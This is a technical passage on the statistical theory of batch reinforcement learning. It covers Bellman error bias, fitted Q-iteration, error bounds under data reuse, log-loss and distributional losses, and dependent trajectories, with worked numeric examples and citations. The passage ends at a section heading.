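Since the Bellman operator T leaves only Q* unchanged, a natural plan is to look for an f that is close to Tf. The *Bellman error* of f is the mean squared difference between the two over the data distribution, E_μ[(f − Tf)²]. The learner cannot compute Tf from a batch, so the obvious substitute uses the one next state in each record:

L̂(f; f) = the average over the records of ( f(s,a) − r − γ max f(s′,a′) )².

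The first f in L̂(f; f) is the function being tested, and the second gives the value of the next state. The trouble arises because the two are the same function.

To see why, split the term in parentheses into f(s,a) − Tf(s,a) and Tf(s,a) − r − γ max f(s′,a′). For a given state and action, the second part averages to zero, because Tf is the average of r + γ max f(s′,a′). The cross term therefore vanishes when we square the sum and average it. If the state and action determine the reward, what remains is the identity that Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, use as their starting point:

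E[L̂(f; f)] = E_μ[(f − Tf)²] + γ² · E_μ[ Var( max f(s′,a′) ) ].

The last term is the variance of the next state's value, given the current state and action. It does not measure how wrong f is, and it is smallest for functions that give all next states similar values.

Suppose a doctor can discharge a patient for a reward of 0.4 or treat the patient for no immediate reward. A treated patient is equally likely to be well or ill at the next visit, which gives a reward of 1 if the patient is well and 0 if the patient is ill. The process then ends. With γ = 0.9, treatment has a value of 0.9 · ½ = 0.45, so it is the better choice. If past doctors treated two patients in three, 40% of the records are treatments, 20% are discharges, 20% are visits by well patients and 20% are visits by ill patients. The table compares Q* with a wrong function f.

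| | Treat | Discharge | Well | Ill | Bellman error | Variance term | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q* | 0.45 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| f | 0.36 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.013 | 0.053 |

The wrong function has the smaller loss, and more data will not change that. Its policy discharges every patient and gives up 0.05 each time.

A second, independent next state for each record would solve the problem. Half the squared difference between the values of the two next states is an unbiased estimate of the variance, and the learner can subtract it. *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Jin and Li, 2021) shows that ordinary empirical risk minimisation then works with almost no assumptions about F or the data. A simulator can generate the second next state, which hospital records don't include.

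Duan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do as well in general with one next state per record. For any number of states S, they construct a problem with a single action and a class of only two functions. The expected Bellman error of the function the algorithm returns exceeds the lowest in the class by at least a constant times √S/n, or by a constant if √S is larger than n. A patient record with 50 yes/no entries has 2⁵⁰ possible states, and the square root of that is about 34 million. Learning from fewer records than that therefore requires a further assumption about F or the problem.

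### Fitting to a frozen target

*Fitted Q-iteration*, which Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel introduced in 2005, keeps the two roles of f apart. It starts from any function f₀ in F and repeats two steps:

1. For each record, compute the target y = r + γ max f(s′,a′), where f is the current function.
2. Find the function g in F with the smallest average squared difference between g(s,a) and y, and make it the new current function.

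Each pass is an ordinary regression with (s,a) as the input and y as the output. The identity still holds, but with the current function f held fixed it reads

E[L̂(g; f)] = E_μ[(g − Tf)²] + γ² · E_μ[ Var( max f(s′,a′) ) ].

The variance term is the same for every candidate g, so the candidate closest to Tf has the smallest expected loss. Suppose F contains only the two functions in the table and the learner starts from f, the wrong one. The values of Tf are 0.36 for treatment, 0.4 for discharge, 1 for a well patient and 0 for an ill one. Against these targets Q* has an expected loss of 0.016 and f has 0.053, so with enough data the regression selects Q*, and the next pass selects it again.

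Chen and Jiang note that DQN, which learned to play Atari games from screen images, approximates fitted Q-iteration when it runs on recorded data and updates its target network slowly.

### The guarantee for one fixed target

Let f be a target function chosen before anyone looks at the data, such as f₀, and let ĝ be the result of the regression. The goal is to bound E_μ[(ĝ − Tf)²].

Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound already give an answer. The squared loss lies between 0 and Vmax² = 100, so with a million functions, a million transitions and δ = 0.05 the uniform margin is 100 · √(17.5/2,000,000), or about 0.30. The mean squared error is at most twice that, 0.59, which is a root-mean-square error of 0.77 on a scale of 10. A sharper argument compares each function with Tf record by record. Define the *excess loss* of g on a record as

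X(g) = (g(s,a) − y)² − (Tf(s,a) − y)².

The proof has five steps.

1. **The mean.** By the identity above, the variance terms cancel and E[X(g)] = E_μ[(g − Tf)²]. This is the quantity to bound.
2. **The variance.** Factor the difference of squares into X(g) = (g − Tf)(g + Tf − 2y). All three values lie between 0 and Vmax, so the second factor is at most 2Vmax in size. The variance of X(g) is therefore at most E[X(g)²] ≤ 4Vmax² · E[X(g)].
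3. **Bernstein's inequality and the union bound.** Write Λ = ln(|F|/δ). With probability at least 1−δ, every g in F satisfies E[X(g)] ≤ (average of X(g) over the records) + √(2 · Var[X(g)] · Λ/n) + 4Vmax²Λ/(3n).
4. **The minimiser.** The regression chose ĝ because no function in F has a smaller empirical loss. If Tf is in F, the loss of ĝ is at most that of Tf, so the average of X(ĝ) is at most 0. *This is the line that uses Bellman completeness*, the assumption that Tf is in F for every f in F.
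5. **Solving for the error.** Let D = E[X(ĝ)]. Steps 2 to 4 give D ≤ √(8Vmax² · D · Λ/n) + 4Vmax²Λ/(3n). The right-hand side grows only as √D, so D cannot be large. Solving the quadratic gives D ≤ 10.5 · Vmax²Λ/n.

The error is thus of order Vmax² ln(|F|/δ)/n. Chen and Jiang's proof also covers classes that are not quite complete, which doubles the variance bound and raises the constant from 10.5 to 56/3. With a million transitions their bound is

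(56/3) · 100 · 16.8 / 1,000,000 = 0.031,

and its square root is 0.18. With the smaller constant for an exactly complete class it would be 0.13. Hoeffding's inequality would need about 355 million transitions to guarantee 0.18, because its bound on the mean squared error shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n.

The gain comes from the variance in step 2. Suppose a function g misses Tf by 0.18 everywhere, so its mean excess loss is 0.032. A single X(g) has a standard deviation of at most 20 · 0.18 = 3.6, so the average over a million records has a standard deviation of at most 0.0036. The mean is at least nine standard deviations above zero, and it is very unlikely that any of a million such functions would fit the data better than Tf. For a function that misses by 0.05, the mean excess loss is 0.0025 and the average has a standard deviation of up to 0.001. Among a million of these, thousands could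 fit the data better than Tf by chance. The regression may well pick one of them, but this does little harm because they are all close to Tf.

The proof requires the regression target to be fixed in advance. Only the first pass meets this requirement, because later targets come from the same records.

If F is not complete, step 4 fails and the learner can at best find the member of F closest to Tf. The *inherent Bellman error* ε_F is the largest value, over all f in F, of the smallest E_μ[(g − Tf)²] that any g in F achieves. In the treatment example with only two functions in F, the image Tf of the wrong function is in neither, and the closest member is Q*, which is off by 0.09 on the treatment records. The inherent Bellman error is 0.4 · 0.09² = 0.003. In general, Chen and Jiang's argument gives

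E_μ[(ĝ − Tf)²] ≤ ε_F + √(32 · Vmax²Λ · ε_F/n) + (56/3) · Vmax²Λ/n.

With a million transitions and ε_F = 0.01, the three terms are 0.010, 0.023 and 0.031, which gives a bound of 0.25 on the root-mean-square error. More data shrinks the last two terms, but the bound never falls below 0.1. The middle term is proportional to the geometric mean of the other two, so it never dominates.

Munos and Szepesvári (2008) introduced the inherent Bellman error (without the square) in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration* because the usual measure from regression theory, how closely a class can approximate a fixed set of target functions, does not detect when fitted iteration diverges. In some small published examples, the fitted functions diverge even though the class contains the optimal value function and the learner computes every backward step without sampling error. The inherent Bellman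 error in those examples is infinite.

### Infinite classes

The union bound in step 3 needs a finite class, and covering numbers extend it to infinite ones. Munos and Szepesvári count the functions needed to approximate F only at the sampled points, since functions that agree there have the same empirical loss. They bound this count, the covering number, using the *pseudo-dimension* of F, which is the largest number of points, each paired with a threshold, at which members of F can lie above or below the thresholds in every possible pattern. For linear functions it is about the number of weights. If the functions take values between 0 and B and the pseudo-dimension is d, the covering number at accuracy α is at most e(d+1)(2eB/α)^d, however many points there are. With d = 10, B = 10 and α = 0.1, the logarithm of this bound is about 66, compared with 14 for a class of a million functions.

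Their sample sizes are much larger than Chen and Jiang's. For one step with squared error, a million functions and a root-mean-square error ε of 0.18, their bound requires about 10¹⁴ sampled states. This is partly because the constants are large and partly because the proof does not use the variance, so the number of states grows as 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε². They also need more samples because they fit functions of the state alone. The target is then a maximum over actions of estimated averages, which is too high on average. To control this bias, the learner must simulate many next states for every action, and the total sample size grows as 1/ε⁶. With Q-functions, the maximum in Tf is inside the average, so a single recorded next state gives an unbiased target.

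Duan and colleagues measure the size of a class by its *Rademacher complexity*. Each record gets a random sign, +1 or −1, and the complexity is the average of the best correlation that any function in F achieves with the signs. It is high if the class is rich enough to fit pure noise. The resulting error bounds are of order 1/√n, as with Hoeffding. For the faster rate they use a *local* version, which considers only functions close to the best fit. These have small variance, as in the Bernstein argument. The *critical radius* is roughly the r at which the functions within squared distance r of the best fit have complexity r, and it takes the place of ln(|F|/δ)/n.

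For linear functions with d features, the critical radius is at most 2d/n. With ten features, ten stages and a million records per stage, the bound on the Bellman error averaged over the stages is about 0.68 using the ordinary complexity and 0.0025 using the local one, ignoring unstated constants and assuming no inherent Bellman error. Duan and colleagues give similar bounds for kernel methods and for linear functions that use only a few of many features. When the function class is not complete, their fast bound has the same three kinds of terms as Chen and Jiang's.

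### Estimating the variance with a second class

One way to deal with the variance term is to freeze the target. The other is to estimate the term and subtract it. Antos, Szepesvári and Munos (2008), in *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration*, did this to evaluate a given policy by adding an auxiliary function to the loss. Chen and Jiang analyse the version that estimates Q*.

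The variance term is the error that remains when the best possible predictor tries to guess r + γ max f(s′,a′) from s and a. That predictor is Tf. The learner can therefore run this regression over a second class G and use the smallest loss it finds as an estimate of the variance term. The *minimax method* chooses the f in F that minimises

max over g in G of [ L̂(f; f) − L̂(g; f) ].

In the treatment example, suppose G contains Tf for both candidates. The best g for Q* has an expected loss of 0.081, so the estimated Bellman error is 0.081 − 0.081 = 0. For the wrong function, the estimate is 0.053 − 0.013 = 0.040. With enough data, the learner chooses Q*.

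F now only has to contain Q*, and the completeness requirement applies to G instead, which must contain Tf for every f in F. This helps because in fitted Q-iteration, adding a function to F can require adding its image under T, then the image of that image, and so on. If G lacks Tf, the learner overestimates the variance, subtracts too much and makes f look better than it is.

Antos and colleagues proved that the loss of the final policy shrinks as n^(−1/4) when the data are a single trajectory of dependent transitions. For independent transitions and finite classes, Chen and Jiang used the Bernstein argument to improve this rate to n^(−1/2). Their bound contains ln(|F||G|/δ) instead of ln(|F|/δ). For infinite classes, Duan and colleagues get a fast rate from the local complexities of F and G, but they need a stronger coverage assumption.

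The practical drawback is a nested optimisation, since each candidate f needs its own best g. Chen and Jiang show that when G = F and the minimum of the objective is 0, the minimiser is a fixed point of fitted Q-iteration, meaning a function that the next regression leaves unchanged. When the minimum is above 0, fitted Q-iteration has no fixed point and oscillates.

### Losses other than squared error

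Squared error works as a regression loss because the prediction that minimises its average is the mean of the targets, and the mean is Tf. The absolute error would not do, since its minimiser is the median. Squared error is not the only loss with this property, though. If we rescale values to lie between 0 and 1, the *log-loss* of a prediction x for a target y is

y · ln(1/x) + (1 − y) · ln(1/(1 − x)),

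and its average is also smallest when x is the mean of y. Ayoub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Switching the Loss Reduces the Cost in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, put it in place of squared error in fitted Q-iteration and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

Squared error and log-loss give the same answer when the class is unrestricted, but with a restricted class the learner has to trade errors at some inputs against errors at others, and the two losses weigh these errors differently. Predicting 0.05 when the mean is 0.01 is as bad in squared error as predicting 0.54 when the mean is 0.50, but about eight times as bad in log-loss. Targets whose mean is close to 0 or 1 also have little noise, so log-loss gives more weight to the more reliable records.

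*Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where this decides which function the learner selects. The example has a common input, whose target is always 1 − 1/(2n), and a rare input, which has probability 1/n and a target of 0 or 1 with equal chance. The function class contains the true function and a wrong one that predicts 0 at the rare input and is too low by 1/(3√n) at the common input.

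When n = 10,000, there is at least an 18% chance that the rare input appears exactly once and its target is 0. The true function then has a squared error of 0.25 on that record and none elsewhere. The wrong function has no error on that record and a total squared error of 0.11 on the others, so minimizing squared error selects the wrong function. The wrong function's log-loss is lower than the true function's by ln 2 ≈ 0.69 on the rare record but higher by about 31 on the rest, so minimizing log-loss selects the true function.

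The same happens with decisions in a one-stage example by Foster and Krishnamurthy, which Wang, Kallus and Sun (2024) simplify in *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning*. The learner minimises a cost between 0 and 1. The best policy has an expected cost of at most 1/n, but with probability at least 0.1, the expected cost of the policy learned by squared-error regression is at least 1/(32√n) higher.

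The proof for the log-loss follows the earlier pattern but uses the Hellinger distance h, here between two coin flips with means p and q and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Any two such means satisfy

|p − q| ≤ 8√p · h + 20h².

Minimising the log-loss keeps the average of h² at about ln(|F|/δ)/n. The first term therefore shrinks as 1/√n and the second as 1/n, and the first nearly vanishes when the mean cost p is close to 0. For a one-stage problem with A actions, rewards in [0,1], records that show the reward of every action and a best policy with expected reward v*, this gives a suboptimality of at most

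16 · √( 2(1 − v*) · A · ln(|F|/δ)/n ) + 136 · A · ln(|F|/δ)/n.

With two actions, a million functions and a million records, the bound is 0.097 when v* = 0.5 and 0.009 when v* = 0.999.

The 2024 paper by Ayoub and colleagues extends the result to fitted Q-iteration under the usual assumptions of coverage and completeness. With total costs scaled between 0 and 1, the leading term of the bound for squared-error loss is of order √(C · ln(|F|/δ)/n). With log-loss, the quantity under the root is also multiplied by the expected cost of the best policy. The improvement is therefore large when a good policy almost always reaches its goal and disappears when even the best policy often fails.

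Their experiments support this in small problems. In one, an underpowered car has to climb a hill within 800 steps, and the data come from up to 30,000 trajectories of random actions. With log-loss, the learner found a near-optimal policy from data with a single successful trajectory, but with squared error it needed more successes. Part of this gap may come from the optimiser, which was not guaranteed to find the best squared-error fit in this model.

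The 2025 paper removes this doubt in a pole-balancing task by solving the squared-error regression exactly. With a small set of features, log-loss still failed less often than squared error. With a larger set, the methods performed similarly, although log-loss learned fastest. This fits the theory, since a richer class involves fewer trade-offs. The 2024 experiments used neural networks on two Atari games. On Seaquest, log-loss beat squared error and matched C51, a more complex method. On Asterix, it did no better than squared error, and both did worse than C51.

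C51 is a *distributional* method, meaning it predicts the probabilities of different returns instead of only their mean. Wang and colleagues analyse distributional methods that fit the distribution by maximum likelihood, and prove that the error of these methods adapts to the variance of the return as well as to its mean. The table gives their suboptimality rates.

| Loss | Worst case | Best policy has a cost near 0 | Returns have a variance near 0 |
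|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1/√n |
| Log-loss | 1/√n | 1/n | 1/√n |
| Maximum likelihood | 1/√n | 1/n | 1/n |

The example for the last column has one state and two actions. One action always costs ½, and the other costs 0 or 1 with an average just above ½. The best policy's cost has no variance, but a learner that fits only means, with either of the other losses, can wrongly judge the two actions equally good. With probability at least ¼, its policy's expected cost is 1/(8√n) above the optimum.

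Distributional methods need the stronger assumption that the class contains the whole distribution of the return, not just its mean. In problems with several stages, the completeness condition applies to distributions too. For regression with values in [0,1], *Second-Order Bounds for [0,1]-Valued Regression via Betting Loss* (2025) gives another way to adapt to the variance. It derives a loss from betting-based confidence sets, and the minimiser of that loss has a variance-dependent bound without any model of the variance.

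In deep networks, some of the advantage of log-loss over squared error may be unrelated to sample size. *XQC* (2025) attributes it to more stable gradient descent. Cross-entropy, the general form of log-loss, is better conditioned than squared error, and its gradient with respect to the network's predictions is bounded, while that of squared error is not. The bounds in this section cannot capture this effect because they assume that the learner finds the exact minimiser.

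## Making the bound hold at every iteration and every stage

Fitted Q-iteration repeats its regression many times (100 in the running example). The one-step guarantee covers only the first regression, because every later target comes from a regression on the same records.

The regression's error can be much larger when the learner chooses the next-state values after seeing the data. Suppose there are 10,000 records of one state and action, all with reward 0, whose next states are drawn independently from 20,000 equally likely ones. The regression estimates the backed-up value by averaging 0.9 times the next states' values over the records. If the learner assigns each next state a value between 0 and 10 before seeing the records, the estimate's typical error is at most 0.045. If the learner instead looks at the records first and gives 10 to every next state that appears in them and 0 to the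 rest, the regression returns 9. About 39% of the states appear, so the true backed-up value is about 3.5.

Fitted Q-iteration can drift towards such a function without searching for one. In a patient's history, the next state of one record is the starting state of the following record. If the patient did well by chance after that second visit, the regression may fit too high a value at that state, and the next iteration carries the overestimate into the target of the earlier record. The five-step proof for a fixed target then fails only at the step that uses Bernstein's inequality, which requires the excess losses to be independent draws. They are not independent if the target depends on the records.

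### Why dividing δ by the number of iterations is not enough

By the union bound, giving each of the K regressions a failure probability of δ/K keeps the chance of any failure at most δ. In the running example, this raises the logarithm from ln(|F|/δ) = 16.8 to ln(|F|K/δ) = 21.4. This would be enough if the learner had fixed all K targets in advance, but it doesn't address targets that depend on the data.

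The one-step guarantee applies to one fixed target at a time. For each target, the regression fails on at most a share δ/K = 0.0005 of all possible batches, but these bad batches can differ from target to target. With a million possible targets, the shares can add up to 500, so every batch might be bad for some target in F. If the batch also determines the target, the learner could end up with a batch that is bad for its target every time.

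*Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* computes every pass of its algorithm from the same batch, but its proof treats the function from the previous pass as if it were fixed. The proof bounds the error of one regression and then assigns δ/K to each pass. The stated sample size therefore contains ln(K/δ) and one term proportional to the pseudo-dimension of F, but no term for the choice of target. Covering the possible targets would add roughly a second term of the same size, so the order of the bound would not change. However, the constants in the theorem are too small for the proof to justify.

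### Fresh records or a bound over all pairs

One valid repair is to use new records in each iteration. Munos and Szepesvári explain why this works. The target for iteration k depends only on the records of earlier iterations, so it is independent of the new ones. Conditional on any target, the one-step guarantee applies to the new records as if the learner had fixed that target in advance. Averaging over the possible targets leaves the failure probability at δ/K, so the union bound over the K iterations is now valid.

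The cost is that each regression gets only n/K records. With a million transitions and 100 iterations, that is 10,000. Chen and Jiang's constant then bounds the mean squared error by

(56/3) · 100 · 21.4 / 10,000 = 4.0,

a root-mean-square error of 2.0 on a scale of 10.

Splitting the batch into two halves and alternating between them keeps the targets independent of the regression data for only the first two regressions. The third regression reuses the first half, and its target depends on that half because it comes from a function fitted on the second half to targets computed from a function fitted on the first.

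The other repair keeps all the records and asks for more from the probability bound. Chen and Jiang apply Bernstein's inequality to every pair of functions, a candidate g and a target f, and take the union bound over all |F|² pairs. With probability at least 1−δ, the batch is then good for every target in F at the same time. Every function that fitted Q-iteration produces is in F, so it no longer matters how the records influenced the choice. The logarithm becomes ln(|F|²/δ) = 30.6, and the bound on the mean squared error is

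(56/3) · 100 · 30.6 / 1,000,000 = 0.057,

a root-mean-square error of 0.24.

| Treatment of the targets | Logarithm | Records per regression | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One target, fixed in advance | ln(\|F\|/δ) = 16.8 | 1,000,000 | 0.18 |
| Fresh records in each of 100 iterations | ln(\|F\|K/δ) = 21.4 | 10,000 | 2.0 |
| The same records, all pairs of functions | ln(\|F\|²/δ) = 30.6 | 1,000,000 | 0.24 |

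Splitting the data would need about 70 million transitions to match the 0.24. For a finite class whose targets come from the class itself, reusing the data gives a better bound even with two iterations, because splitting then doubles the whole logarithm, while reuse doubles only ln|F|.

The bound for reusing the batch does not depend on K, because a single event, that the batch is good for all pairs, makes every later regression accurate, however many there are. A user can therefore decide when to stop by looking at the fitted functions. The argument for splitting does not allow this, because the learner must divide the batch beforehand.

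As worded, Chen and Jiang's lemma gives the bound with probability 1−δ for each target f separately, which would not cover a target learned from the same data. Their proof takes a union bound over all targets, so the bound holds for all of them at once, and their theorem on fitted Q-iteration relies on this stronger form.

### The same comparison with a simulator

Munos and Szepesvári had already proved both versions in 2008, for value functions of the state alone. In each iteration, their learner draws N states and simulates M next states for every action. Their Lemma 1 applies to a fixed target, and Lemma 2 extends the result to a random target that may depend on the same samples. The bound in Lemma 2 uses the covering number of the class of differences f − Tg, with f and g in F, instead of the covering number of F.

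This larger class is manageable because T shrinks distances. If every function in F lies within some distance of a representative, then every function Tg lies at least as close to the image of a representative under T. For the linear functions with ten weights, the logarithm of the covering number was 53. For the differences f − Tg, it is at most about 119. This is slightly more than double because f and Tg each need a representative and the allowed error is split between them.

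Reuse also increases M, the number of simulated next states. If the target is fixed, the average of the M simulated values at each state must be close to its expected value for that target only, and M grows with ln(N|A|/δ), where |A| is the number of actions. If the target depends on the samples, the average must be close to its expected value for every g in F, so the size of the class enters the bound a second time. With 100,000 states, two actions and a million functions, the logarithm rises from about 17 to 31.

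For infinite classes, Munos and Szepesvári work out the best split of a fixed total of n samples between N and M. For least-squares fitting, and up to logarithms, their bound on the root-mean-square estimation error is of order

- (K·d/n)^(1/6) with fresh samples in each iteration, and
- (d₋·d/n)^(1/6) with the same samples throughout,

where d is the pseudo-dimension of F and d₋ that of the differences. Reuse is better when K is larger than d₋. With 100 iterations and d₋ = 20, it lowers the bound by about a quarter. The best K grows roughly as 1/(1−γ), so the advantage of reuse increases as γ approaches 1. Their proof for reused samples still divides δ by K, which is harmless but unnecessary, since their argument already covers all targets in one event.

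They also compared the two variants on a simulated problem. The state is the accumulated use of a product, such as the odometer reading of a car, and at each step the owner keeps the product or replaces it at a cost of 30. Upkeep costs four times the reading, and γ is 0.6. The learner fitted polynomials of degree 5 at 100 states for ten iterations. With fresh samples, it simulated 10 next states per state and action in each iteration. With reuse, it simulated 100 per state and action once, so both variants used the same total. Over 50 runs, reuse barely increased the bias of the fitted value function and clearly reduced its variance.

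The theory did not guarantee this outcome. By their count, polynomials of degree 5 have a pseudo-dimension of 7, and d₋ is at least as large, so ten iterations is near or below the point where the bounds favor reuse. The test is also easy because the state is one-dimensional, the horizon is short, and the learner had 100 next states for each state and action, whereas a batch of hospital records has one.

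### Backward recursion over stages

In a problem with H stages, the learner fits one function per stage, starting from the last. The target at stage h is the function fitted for stage h+1. If the records are whole trajectories, this target again depends on the records used in the regression at stage h, because the next states at stage h are the starting states at stage h+1.

A union bound over pairs works here too, but the learner needs one for each stage because the stages have different transition probabilities and data distributions, and perhaps different function classes. A batch that is good for stage 3 may therefore be bad for stage 4. The logarithm becomes ln(H|F|²/δ). With 10 stages, a million functions for each, Vmax = 10 and a million records per stage, the logarithm rises from 30.6 to 32.9 and the error bound from 0.24 to 0.25. With 50 stages and the same Vmax, the error bound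 would still be 0.25.

The discounted problem needs no ln K factor for its K iterations, because they all use the same operator T, the same class and the same records. Such a factor in a bound for reused data therefore suggests that the proof treated each iteration as a separate regression.

*Provable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Structured Cyclic MDPs* (Lee, Cristello Sarteau and Kosorok, 2026) studies a problem with both stages and iterations. Its motivating example is the management of type 1 diabetes, where decisions in the morning, later in the day and overnight rely on different information, and the cycle repeats every day. The algorithm keeps one Q-function per stage and refits all of them in every iteration from the same records. In the theorem, the logarithm for a stage contains the number of iterations, the number of stages and the covering number of that stage's class, but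 no term for the functions that supply the targets. A union bound over separate regressions with fixed targets has the same form, so the theorem as stated does not show how it accounts for the targets' dependence on the records.

A bound that holds uniformly over all targets would cover every stage and any number of iterations, and would be only modestly looser. Within a stage, the next value in the target comes from that stage's own Q-function, and at the end of the stage it comes from the next stage's function. The union bound therefore runs over triples made up of the candidate and the two functions behind its target. With three stages, 100 iterations and a covering number of a million for each class, the logarithm would rise from 23 to 46, which would increase the statistical part of the error by about 40%.

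### Targets from a class larger than F

In the cases so far, reusing the same data at every iteration adds little to the error bound because the targets are built from a function class whose complexity is already included in the bound. Some algorithms build their targets from other components as well.

Confidence bonuses are the most common case. Methods that guard against thin data subtract from each estimate an allowance for its uncertainty. Suppose the Q-functions are linear, so that a function is a weight vector w applied to a vector φ(s,a) of d features. The usual allowance is

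β · √( φ(s,a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s,a) ),

where Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over the records, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix, and β sets the level of caution. The allowance is large for feature vectors that point in directions the records rarely cover. The value that the learner passes back to the previous stage is the maximum over actions of the estimate minus the allowance.

This value depends on the weights and also on the matrix Λ, which has d(d+1)/2 separate entries. The logarithm of a covering number grows roughly in proportion to the number of free parameters. With ten features, adding the bonus raises the parameter count for a pair of linear functions from 20 to 75, which nearly doubles the error bound. With 100 features, the count rises from 200 to 5,250, and the bound grows by a factor of about five.

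At that point splitting the data becomes attractive again, once the features clearly outnumber the stages. With ten stages, using fresh trajectories for each stage requires ten times as many records, but the bound then has to cover only the d parameters of the regression itself. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the required sample size for ten features is proportional to 10 · 10 = 100 with splitting and 75 with reuse. For 100 features, it is proportional to 10 · 100 = 1,000 with splitting and 5,250 with reuse.

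Attitudes to risk can also enlarge the targets. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, replace the average over next states with

max over b of { b + E[ u(V(s′) − b) ] },

where V is the value of the next state and u is a concave utility function. A suitable u turns this into the average over the worst tenth of outcomes, for example. Wang and colleagues note that in the linear setting this calls for guarantees over a richer class of value functions. The learner needs a regression for each b and then picks b from the fitted results, so b depends on the data just as V does.

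The number b by itself adds little to the logarithm. For the worst-tenth criterion, changing b by 0.001 changes u by at most 0.01, so if b lies between 0 and 10, a grid of 10,000 values is enough for accuracy 0.01 and adds 9.2 to the logarithm. Their linear algorithms also use pessimistic estimates, which enlarge the class of targets as well.

### Policies that the learner chose from the same data

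*Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* introduced *fitted Q-evaluation*, which estimates the return of a given policy π. It works like fitted Q-iteration, except that the target uses the value of the action π(s′) at the next state instead of the largest value. The theorem for this estimator assumes that π is fixed. But in each round, the paper's main algorithm learns a policy from the batch, evaluates it on the same batch, and uses the result to adjust the weights on its constraints.

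The end-to-end guarantee covers K iterations and each of the objectives, but it has no term for the choice of policy or the number of rounds. The constraint weights also enter the next round's targets, so those targets depend on the data too.

For a finite class F, the correction is small. Each policy picks the best action according to some function in F, so there are at most |F| policies. A union bound over candidate functions, target functions and policies gives ln(|F|³/δ) = 44.4, which raises the error bound from 0.24 to 0.29. There are only a few constraint weights, and a grid over them adds a few units to the logarithm per constraint.

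The error bound is smaller when each policy comes from a single function. If a learner combines 100 functions, one from each of 100 rounds, into one policy, there can be |F|¹⁰⁰ different policies. The logarithm is then about 1,400 and the error bound is 1.6, not much better than with fresh data in every iteration. The paper avoids this by evaluating each round's policy separately and averaging the estimates.

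When F is infinite, representatives for F also serve for the targets of fitted Q-iteration, because the largest value over actions changes by no more than the function does. They may not serve for the targets of policy evaluation, because a small change in the function can switch the best action. Suppose f gives drug A a value of 5.000 and drug B a value of 5.001 in every state. Lowering the value of B by 0.002 changes the maximum by only 0.001 but switches the policy from B to A everywhere. If another function g gives B a value of 10 and A a value of 0, the evaluation target for g changes by 9 with a discount factor of 0.9.

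Covering numbers for F therefore do not measure the complexity of the policies that F generates. Antos, Szepesvári and Munos, whose method alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, introduced the *VC-crossing dimension* to measure this. It is the VC dimension of the sets of states in which one function exceeds another. These comparisons determine which action is best, so the dimension limits how many different policies the learner could produce on the recorded states.

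### Leaving out one state

When the state space is small, a leave-one-out argument like Yin and Wang's avoids a bound over the whole class of value functions. The learner solves a model estimated from transition counts, and the argument must bound the gap between the average of the estimated optimal value V̂ over the recorded next states and its true average. But V̂ depends on all the records, including those next states.

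With 1,000 states and values between 0 and 10, a grid with spacing 0.01 has 1,000 values per state and therefore contains 1,000¹⁰⁰⁰ value functions. The natural logarithm of that number is about 6,900. With 10,000 records for each state and action, a union bound over the grid guarantees only that the one-step error is at most about 5.3, which is of little use.

The leave-one-out argument handles one state s at a time.

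1. Change the estimated model so that the process ends on reaching s and pays a fixed amount u. Call the optimal value in the changed model V̂ᵤ.
2. V̂ᵤ does not depend on any transition recorded in state s, because the changed model never uses them. For a fixed u, Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to the average of V̂ᵤ over the next states recorded after s.
3. If u equals V̂(s), the change makes no difference to the value of any state, and V̂ᵤ is the same function as V̂.
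4. The number V̂(s) does depend on the records, but it is a single number. A grid of 1,000 values for u covers it, since changing u by some amount changes V̂ᵤ by no more than that amount.

The union bound now covers 1,000 states, two actions and 1,000 values of u. The logarithm, including the factor 2/δ, is 18, and the error bound falls from 5.3 to about 0.27.

The argument needs each state to have its own records and its own parameters. In a regression with shared weights, each state's records influence the fitted values of all other states. Deleting one state's records changes the regression only slightly, but does not make the result independent of those records in the way step 2 requires.

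### Records from the same trajectory

All the calculations above treat the n transitions as independent draws, but consecutive visits by one patient are similar. In the extreme case, the batch is a single long trajectory, such as one from a machine that ran without interruption.

Antos and colleagues analyse that case under a *mixing condition*, which limits how much the distant future depends on the past. They assume that the recorded process is stationary (its distribution does not change over time) and that the dependence between events m steps apart falls exponentially with m. The coefficient measuring this dependence is roughly the largest change that knowing the past can make to the probability of any future event.

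The standard proof cuts the trajectory into blocks. Suppose the coefficient falls as exp(−m/10) and the trajectory has a million steps.

1. Cut the trajectory into blocks of 150 steps, and sort them alternately into two groups of about 3,333 blocks each.
2. Two neighboring blocks in the same group are 150 steps apart, so the coefficient between them is about 3 in 10 million. Treating the blocks of one group as independent adds at most 3,333 times this amount, or 0.001, to the failure probability.
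3. Apply Bernstein's inequality and the union over pairs to the block averages in each group, with 3,333 in place of n.

The resulting error bound is about 4.2, compared with 0.24 for a million independent records. The first figure is a worst case because it counts a block of 150 steps as a single record.

Much of the loss is avoidable if we only need accuracy on the recorded states. Given the current state and action, the next state is drawn independently of everything earlier. For a fixed target, the noise in each record therefore has mean zero given all the earlier records. Versions of Bernstein's inequality for such sequences, combined with the union over pairs, give an average squared error on the recorded states and actions of the usual order, Vmax² ln(|F|²/δ)/n, without any mixing condition. Mixing is needed to conclude that the recorded states represent the distribution μ. If a machine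 spends its first month in one mode and never returns to it, the records from that month are a poor guide to its long-run behavior, however many there are.

Batches with many separate trajectories don't need a mixing condition either, because each trajectory can serve as a block. If the million transitions come from 100,000 unrelated patients with ten visits each, the proof works with 100,000 in place of n and gives an error bound of 0.76. The true error may be much closer to 0.24 if visits by the same patient differ a lot.

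*Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* uses a concentration inequality for independent samples, but its car-racing batch consists of about 94,000 transitions from about 1,500 trajectories. Counting trajectories instead of transitions as the independent samples would make the bound on the regression error about eight times as large.

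## From regression error to the loss of the final policy

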